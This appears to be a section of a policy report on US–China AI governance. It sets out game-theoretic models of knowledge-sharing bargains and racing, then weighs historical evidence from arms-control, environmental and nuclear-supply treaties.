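Most joint laboratories would need research from a state at the frontier, and that state would want something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) model the simplest such exchange, in which a leader shares discoveries with one rival and the rival stops racing in return. The title refers to the nuclear bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear energy.

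### How the model works

In the model, two states accumulate units of AI knowledge, and the leader starts g units ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and may produce one new unit. Either state's research may also cause an accident that hurts both equally.

Each unit brings in income forever. If only one state has it, that state gets all the income, and if both have it, they split the income equally. A leader that shares a unit therefore gives up half of its income from that unit.

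One of the discoveries will eventually be transformative AI, which permanently changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how far away it is. The first state to reach it gains in every later period while the other loses, and neither can change this outcome.

The table lists the main variables and their values in one of the paper's examples. A benefit also counts for 5 per cent less with each period a state waits for it.

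| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a given period | 0.4 |
| t | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| v | Income per period from a unit that only one state has | 0.9 |
| f | Average accident losses to each state per period, for every state doing research | 0.25 |
| w | Winner's gain per period after transformative AI | 1 |
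| k | Loser's loss per period after transformative AI | 4 |

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of research, so the gap between them stays at g. The leader keeps the final discovery, which is transformative AI, and the discoveries that led directly to it. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to hand over a unit, the sharing ends permanently and both states race.

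The bargain holds only if neither state would do better by breaking it. Let D be the value to a state of continuing the deal and R(g) the value of racing from a gap of g, with all future income and losses included. There are then two conditions:

- The laggard stays out of the race if D ≥ R(g).
- The leader keeps sharing if D − R(g + 1) ≥ (v/2) ÷ 0.05.

The right-hand side of the leader's condition is the income it would keep by withholding one unit, and the left-hand side is what it would lose when the race resumed. The gap in that race would be g + 1, because the leader has just made a discovery while the laggard was doing no research.

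### A worked example

With the values in the table, a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 19 today. In each period of the deal, the laggard loses 0.25 on average to the leader's accidents. It also has a 0.36 chance of receiving a unit that will earn it 0.45 a period, worth 8.55 today, and a 0.04 chance of losing the race for good, a loss of 76. Together, these give the laggard an average loss of 0.21 a period, or 2.4 over the expected life of the deal.

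The laggard accepts this loss only if racing would be worse. Solving the model for different gaps gives these results, leaving out income from knowledge that the states already have:

| Gap | Laggard's value from the deal | Laggard's value from racing | What the leader loses if the deal ends | What the leader gains by withholding a unit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 9 | Laggard races |
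| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 9.8 | 9 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.5 | 9 | Leader stops sharing |
| 4 | −2.4 | −10.2 | 7.7 | 9 | Leader stops sharing |

Both states prefer the deal only at a gap of 2, and even then the leader prefers it only slightly. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader to keep racing. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

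If losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would accept even when it is one unit behind, but the leader refuses to share because it has less to fear from losing. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach, because the leader worries more about being overtaken.

According to GovAI's public summary of *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In the full model, discoveries must also be frequent, each must be unlikely to bring transformative AI, and the income from ordinary AI knowledge must be moderate. If that income is low, a laggard far enough behind stops racing, sometimes without being offered anything. If it is very high, the rivals cannot reach a deal, whatever the gap.

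The bargain does little to slow the leader. In the example, the leader has a 4 per cent chance of reaching transformative AI in each period, with or without the deal, so the average wait is 25 periods. Accidents halve because only one state is doing research. Stafford and Trager also expect the leader to feel less pressure to cut corners, but they do not model spending on safety. A government that fears transformative AI itself would get much less from this bargain than from a treaty that stopped everyone.

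### Sharing knowledge or paying cash

A leader could instead pay its rival to stop. If it paid everything at once, the rival could take the money and carry on racing. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the gap between the two widens as the leader keeps making discoveries and the rival stands still, growing from 2 to 12 after ten discoveries, for example.

If the leader pays the laggard not to race, the laggard eventually falls so far behind that it would not bother to race anyway, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that, so it has no reason to start paying. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing from the same distance. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

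Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In other cases both methods work, or only cash does. Cash also leaves the laggard further behind, so an unexpected quarrel is less likely to restart the race.

This result complicates the design of a joint laboratory. Access to a finished model over a monitored connection is the easiest benefit to withdraw, but a member that only uses the model learns little about building one. Like a state that relies on cash payments, it becomes less able to race with each year, so the leader has less reason to keep providing access. China might well refuse such an arrangement and ask for research results, which the laboratory could not take back.

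Another option is a windfall clause, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes. The winner of a race to artificial general intelligence would give away part of its gains, and the right percentage would remove the incentive to deploy an unsafe system first. But a state that had just gained a decisive advantage might not pay, and no court could make it. Smaller stakes could also undermine a knowledge-sharing deal, as they do in the worked example.

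### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

Stafford and Trager also test their bargain with much weaker monitoring than the basic model assumes. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. It earns nothing from its secret discoveries until it reveals them, and an accident would expose the research. For some values of the variables, the laggard cheats, so the leader never agrees to share. For others it complies, because transformative AI is so distant, or accidents are so likely or harmful, that secret research isn't worth the expense.

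The assumption about accidents is optimistic, since a secret training run could go wrong without anyone abroad noticing. But the paper finds that a lagging state may comply even with no risk of exposure, because it gets the leader's discoveries for free and would have to pay to make its own.

In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard cannot demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader promises to hand over one unit on a fixed schedule. The gap between them then depends on luck. If the leader has a long run of failures, the laggard catches up and there is nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating, and the deal collapses. Such an agreement can still be worth making, but it always risks breaking down by accident.

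In each version, only one state is unable to see what the other is doing, so the results do not show that a deal would survive if neither could see the other's actions. Stafford and Trager think that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

### How information about a rival changes the risk

Governments have to find out how large the gap is before they can strike a bargain that depends on it, and that knowledge can be dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that choose how much safety to sacrifice to win. Each has a capability x and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology and has a 1 − s chance of causing a disaster that ruins both states. If no disaster occurs, the winner gets 1 and the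 loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

Suppose e is 0.9, both capabilities are public and the better performer always wins. The leader's best choice is a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.9, the leader takes no risk. With a gap of 0.45 the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 0.09 it is 90 per cent. When the gap is small, the leader has to cut corners on safety because its rival would otherwise win by doing so.

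If each state knows only its own capability, the leader cannot tell when a rival is close behind, so it reacts less sharply. Secrecy is therefore safer when a small advantage is enough to win and the states are bitter rivals. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

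If the two governments showed each other their unreleased AI models during negotiations, they might discover that they were closer in capability than they had thought, and race harder if the talks then failed. It would be safer to settle the rules for sharing and inspection before comparing the most sensitive systems.

Stafford and Trager are more optimistic about openness. They argue that information does most harm when each state knows exactly what it must do to beat the other, and nobody yet knows what transformative AI requires. States in their model can also respond to what they learn over many periods, and a threat to stop sharing works only if each state can at least partly see what the other is doing. The disagreement may therefore be about timing, with openness helping early on and growing more dangerous as states learn what they must do to win.

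Narrowing the gap between the leader and the laggard can either reduce or increase the danger, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). A capable laggard that regards the leader as a bitter enemy will deploy a technology it doesn't fully understand, because that is its only chance of winning. The risk to both states falls if it catches up. When the two are less hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the situation more dangerous.

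### Two states in control of their research

The model has two players, each able to stop its own research, but China's government would have to restrain a large and changing group of companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones. A third country could also join the race once the laggard had left, so a two-state bargain would probably have to be part of the wider agreement discussed earlier.

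In the model, company research counts as a state's own if the government can control who gets it. Governments have only partial control over AI research. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and American discoveries also leave the country without permission. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on this method. To the extent that extraction works, China has less reason to make concessions for knowledge it can already copy.

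If companies were left to themselves, the leader might be the one to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a race between two profit-seeking firms. In one pattern of behaviour it studies, the firm behind always races, while the leader pauses once it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and resumes when either safety research or its rival catches up. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard stops instead and the leader carries on.

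Research does not come in units, so a real agreement would need another way to measure how much is shared. Stafford and Trager suggest sharing everything up to a certain date, or disclosing agreed milestones on a schedule. If China were six months behind, results more than six months old would be nearly worthless to it, so the United States would have to hand over each discovery about six months after making it, while American companies were still earning money from it.

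The model's most doubtful assumption is that a leader can share the safe part of its research and keep the dangerous part. The laggard receives the same knowledge that leads to transformative AI, only later. The model ends when the leader succeeds, but in reality a rival that had received everything except the last six months of work might soon develop transformative AI itself, unless the leader used its advantage to stop it. Nuclear technology has a clearer physical boundary, because a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to weapons grade.

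### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

Estimates of the gap vary with the yardstick:

| Measure | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the best American model in Stanford University's AI Index, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent | Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* |
| Performance gap between leading models, October 2026 | About 3 per cent | China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) |
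| UK AI Security Institute's estimate for leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* |
| Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* |

These figures can all be right, since a few points on a test may take months to gain. The gap also changes quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter rules on renting chips, together with better defences against copying, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

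The theory cannot show whether the present gap is the right size for a bargain, because nobody can convert months into the model's units. It does suggest why both governments might refuse one. Chinese leaders would see little reason to stop if they believed they were 3 per cent behind, and American leaders who expected a lead of nine months and growing would have little reason to share research.

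American policy aims to widen the country's AI lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a GovAI researcher, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down. None had a clear answer, and the policies she examined implied that a larger lead was always better. Amodei, whom she quotes, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. A longer lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but in Stafford and Trager's model it would also weaken the American motive for offering China anything.

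Historical research supports that part of the model. *Controlling Tomorrow*, which draws on agreements since 1850 and case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, finds that early restraint appeals only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. If so, the best time to approach Washington may be just after a Chinese success, although Beijing would then be least inclined to accept.

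The two governments could instead both agree to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause with the follower six months behind. Most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. A follower that cheated would have fewer new ideas to pick up as it approached the paused leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

That margin shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, a cheating follower would need less than six months. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the countries to accept. If both also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last about 25 months. These dates depend on illustrative payoffs. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months,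 so a pause between near-equals needs much closer monitoring from the start.

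## Which kinds of treaty have changed what states do?

The models above assume that governments respond to well-designed penalties and benefits. Existing treaties offer some evidence on whether governments do.

### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey of that evidence. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer, describes ten years of work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explains that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

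The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and torture, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty seems to raise trade by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, the z-statistic is 2.5. Values above about 2 rarely arise by chance. The conversion lets researchers average unlike results, but a z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so a tiny effect in a very large dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

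Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average, and some seemed to do harm. For example, the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

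The team also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body, so it includes both the penalties of the treaty model and the exclusion of the access model. The weak results for oversight are consistent with the earlier condition for deterrence, which requires a penalty as well as detection.

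This finding rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the 28 treaties in other fields did, including all the security treaties. The team planned the comparison in advance in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not pick out enforcement after seeing the results. But two environmental treaties cannot show what sanctions would do in an agreement about military power. The review also left out bilateral treaties, including most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

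### Whether treaties change states or select them

Governments choose which treaties to join. If they mostly sign those they already intended to keep, members will behave better than outsiders even when the treaty has no effect.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found this pattern among states that accepted Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting certain payments abroad. In data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. The IMF had encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions. After adjusting for unmeasured differences between signatories and non-signatories,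 von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputes the statistical method and argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promises. The prospect of joining could also change what a state does, which matters for the access model. If a state must change its laws before it may enter a joint laboratory, a study that looked only at its behavior after joining would miss that change.

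This kind of selection usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, so it cannot easily explain why Hoffman's team found no average effect outside trade. It casts more doubt on the finding about enforcement, because governments may accept sanctions only in agreements they expect to keep. There is also some doubt about the trade result. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,547 estimates of how much the World Trade Organization and its predecessor have increased trade, and they differ even on whether the effect is positive.

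Other biases make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments often negotiate about problems that are already growing, and when a treaty produces a public good, outsiders benefit too, so comparing them with members can miss the gain. The biggest limitation is that an average over past treaties is a poor guide to an AI treaty with inspectors, sanctions and a joint laboratory, which would have little in common with most of the 53. The review provides fairly good evidence that signing a treaty changes little by itself, but only weak evidence of how much a penalty would add.

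Two of its other results bear on how to negotiate. Agreements among a handful of countries did better than those among hundreds, possibly because small groups already agree on more. An agreement between the United States and China would involve few countries but lack that advantage. Studies that measured effects from the date of signing also found the largest ones, while those that measured from ratification found much smaller effects and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman takes this to mean that the negotiations themselves influence governments. One would expect the same pattern if governments changed course first and accepted the legal duty later.

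### Four treaties compared

Individual treaties show in more detail how penalties and benefits work. All four treaties in the table required states to give up something they had been making.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | INF Treaty (1987) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Destroy chemical weapons and make no more | Destroy biological weapons and make no more |
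| Checks | Members' own reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | Inspectors at bases and factories, plus satellites | International inspectors at weapons sites and chemical plants | None |
| Penalty | Trade restrictions on outsiders; possible loss of treaty privileges for violators | The other party may leave | Loss of rights, sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council | Complaint to the Security Council |
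| Benefit | Money for poorer members | Removal of the other side's missiles | Freer trade in some chemicals; help if attacked | A promise of cooperation in peaceful biology |
| Outcome | Use of the chemicals fell by about 98 per cent | 2,692 missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023; Syria cheated | Large secret Soviet programme |

### The Montreal Protocol

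The Montreal Protocol comes closest to combining the two approaches. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. Richer members contributed to a fund that paid poorer members the extra cost of converting their factories. Poorer members also had about ten more years to comply. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, so there was no country left to punish with trade restrictions, as in the ten-state example when all ten join.

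The problem was also easier to solve than most. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell replacements for them, and the United States expected to gain by cutting its own use even if no other country did. Most environmental agreements have not had these advantages. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a commentary in *Nature* by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who argue that most of these agreements have been ineffective and that many date from an era of more manageable problems.

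Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, although no country admitted making it and the members' own reports had shown nothing wrong. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

### The INF Treaty

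The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other country watched. For 13 years each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they could check what left.

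Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the American government, relying on evidence from its intelligence services, accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it. The only penalty available under the treaty was withdrawal, and the United States left in 2019, freeing both countries to build the missiles again. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, had built up a large arsenal of such missiles.

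The treaty held for about a quarter of a century without a court, a fund or a shared laboratory, because each side wanted the other to eliminate its missiles and could see that it was doing so. It failed once Russia seemed to value having the weapon more than keeping the agreement.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban similar weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Its members declare their chemical weapons, and an international organisation in The Hague checks that the weapons are destroyed and visits commercial plants that handle dangerous chemicals. By 2023 the members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, including the stockpiles of the United States and Russia.

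Inspectors could not find everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up most of its stockpile, but went on using chemical weapons. Investigators from the organisation blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote, which mattered little to Syria. Any member can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of another, much like those in the MIRI draft, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared offending the accused state, provoking a request in return or finding nothing.

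The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no organisation like the one in The Hague that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it, and attributes this to a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Stafford and Trager assume that an accident would expose secret AI research, and this history adds to the doubts about that assumption.

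Inspections don't explain the whole difference between the chemical and biological conventions. States negotiated the chemical convention as the Cold War was ending, when trust was higher. A useful chemical arsenal also takes many tonnes of material, while a biological programme can be hidden in ordinary laboratories. Verification is hard to add to an existing treaty, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* judges that governments would struggle to agree on new duties under the biological convention today. Outside the nuclear field, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the chemical convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have since abandoned.

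### Weapons without a substitute

States may have given up only the weapons they could do without. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Biological weapons fit this claim well. They could infect the side that used them, and nuclear powers already had a more reliable weapon. British analysts at the time expected biological weapons to add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governments accepted a ban without inspections because a violation would not have seriously threatened them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty likewise banned nuclear weapons in orbit when the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile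 Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical.

The paper lists the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Washington Naval Treaty in an appendix but does not discuss them, and they are harder tests. The INF Treaty eliminated modern, effective missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union could still hit the same targets with missiles launched from ships, aircraft or silos at home. Chemical weapons had lost much of their value against troops with masks and protective suits, and the major powers had nuclear and precision weapons instead. The naval treaty may be the strongest challenge, because battleships were the main measure of sea power in 1922. But the treaty capped their number and size rather than stopping naval technology, and the signatories put money into cruisers, submarines and aircraft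 carriers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

The United States and Russia agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals in the START treaties, even though nuclear weapons have no substitute. Both countries kept the technology and gave up surplus warheads. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that extra warheads were worth little once each country could survive an attack and strike back.

So these cases don't refute the claim, but it is difficult to disprove because almost any weapon has some substitute in hindsight, and nuclear weapons have been available as one since 1945. The same paper goes too far in adding that great powers have no precedent for accepting invasive monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's factory gates for years, and the paper's own appendix calls the chemical convention's verification regime "intrusive".

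The claim is a serious warning for AI. A system that could speed up every kind of military research would have no obvious substitute, and its value might not level off as the value of extra warheads did. Existing models and specialised systems, which the MIRI draft would permit, could replace some of what a government gave up. A joint laboratory could replace more of the civilian benefits, but no state could use it to gain a military advantage over the other members. The ban on biological weapons suggests a different route to restraint, since it appealed to states partly because the weapons endangered their owners. Governments might come to see a superintelligent system in the same way, but only if they expected to lose control of it.

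### Which features carry over to AI

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would suit AI chips, which come from even fewer suppliers than the ozone-depleting chemicals did. A fund like the protocol's, which helps poorer countries comply, would be affordable because few of them would have much to give up. The protocol's procedure for tightening limits would also be useful. If members fail to reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without new ratifications. A compute threshold would need a procedure at least as quick, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. But chipmakers have no harmless replacement to sell, and scientists in other countries can't detect a secret training run by measuring the atmosphere, as they can with banned chemicals.

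Inspections of chemical plants are probably the best precedent for inspecting declared data centres. Like data centres, chemical plants are private, profitable and full of trade secrets, and governments have let foreign inspectors into them for decades. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty are a weaker match. Like chips, they are made in factories and inspectors can count them, but they have no civilian use, whereas the owner of a data centre loses income for every hour its chips stand idle.

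Restrictions on AI research are more like those in the Biological Weapons Convention, because forbidden work can look like permitted work and a government can deny violations for years. Any treaty that relies on a research ban, as the MIRI draft does, therefore depends on the kind of promise states have found easiest to break.

The older treaties also gave members more time. The INF parties took three years to destroy their missiles, and the United States later spent five years deciding how to respond to the suspected Russian violation. Neither side expected a few dozen missiles to decide the Cold War. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cooperation usually depends on the threat of later retaliation, and that one successful violation of an agreement on advanced AI might leave the other members unable to retaliate.

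## Has access to technology or research kept states to their commitments?

Civilian nuclear power is the closest precedent for the access model. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses, an idea he called "Atoms for Peace". The idea later entered the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Hymans, 2011). The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five states with nuclear weapons. The other members promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the treaty's members to help one another develop it.

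The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't say how much help a member should get, so the governments that supply nuclear technology decide for themselves. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training and equipment for uses such as medicine, farming and energy. India, Pakistan and Israel can take part because they belong to the agency, although they never joined the treaty, so the programme is a weak reason to join. Reactors and fuel are worth much more, and only a few countries supply them.

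Nuclear suppliers were careless at first. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully, but no inspectors checked, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. According to *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019), most major suppliers began after the test to help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. In 1978 the United States went further and required its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most exporters belong, adopted the same condition in the 1990s.

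### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), the best-known case against the bargain, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier studies had ignored. They linked weapons programmes to the agency's help with the fuel cycle (producing reactor fuel and treating it after use). This kind of help is the most sensitive because the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium for reactors can also make material for bombs.

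The political scientist Nicholas Miller reached a different answer by counting power reactors instead of agreements. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he compared countries in each year from 1954 to 2000 to see which began a weapons programme the following year.

| Situation in a given year | Yearly observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
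| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but 0.51 per cent of 780 is only four weapons programmes, so one country can change the result. Iran's reactor project was dormant when the country began its weapons programme, and when Miller dropped Iran from a simple version of the analysis, the link was no longer close to statistically significant.

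Richer, more industrialised countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs. When Miller adjusted for this, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A basic industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, however, nuclear energy was associated with a lower risk.

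Reactors did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the nine weapons programmes since 1954 in countries that also had an energy programme, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight in countries without one. This result is fragile too, because if North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with one and about 29 per cent without.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be partly right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These countries could still learn from foreign experts, and a supplier can't take that knowledge back. But a country with a working nuclear power station needs fuel for decades. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the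 most common type of reactor. Most of the others had to worry about losing their supply.

Miller suggests that an energy programme also restrains a state by attracting attention. Foreign companies visit, inspectors arrive and intelligence agencies know where to look. A government that wants to avoid this attention can build in secret. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could not identify a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and expected any future one to depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably within a few years of a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

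Training foreign scientists can even slow a weapons effort. Hymans argues that civilian cooperation often hampers developing countries' weapons work by giving their scientists more power, such as the ability to leave if they have contacts abroad.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

None of these studies could assign nuclear help at random. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance*, argues that suppliers use nuclear help to strengthen allies, limit their adversaries' influence and secure oil. Its cases include American help to Iran, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. Governments like these might have wanted a bomb even without help.

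Causation can also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help as cover. To reduce this problem, Miller compared reactors in one year with weapons programmes in the next, but a government might make such plans many years ahead.

Adjusting for more differences between countries can make an estimate less accurate. If foreign help trains engineers who then make a bomb possible, a researcher who compares only countries with equal numbers of engineers will wrongly find that the help made no difference. Miller left such factors out of his main models for this reason, but his data contain only about 15 new weapons programmes in 47 years, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

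### What the nuclear bargain achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but even today only nine do. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, describes the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as mostly successful over several decades but now under strain.

Gibbons concluded that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade governments to join non-proliferation agreements. Egypt, Indonesia and Japan were among those that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for this reason. This is good evidence that access to technology leads more states to join, but weaker evidence that it keeps them to their commitments.

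The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported that no country in good standing with the IAEA and with all its nuclear material under inspection had used declared facilities to make material for weapons. This finding is narrow because a country caught cheating loses its good standing, and the most serious violators worked at undeclared sites.

South Korea is a better example of a supplier changing a government's plans. In the mid-1970s it was buying a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. The United States threatened to block finance for South Korea's next power reactor, and South Korea cancelled the purchase of the French plant in 1976. But American officials also put the wider security relationship in doubt, which was probably the more frightening threat because South Korea relied on American troops to deter North Korea.

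Other countries that credit the bargain with restraining them had further reasons not to build a bomb. Many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and some doubted that a bomb would make them safer. That only nine countries have nuclear weapons is therefore evidence for the whole system of alliances, inspections, sanctions and access to technology, rather than for access alone.

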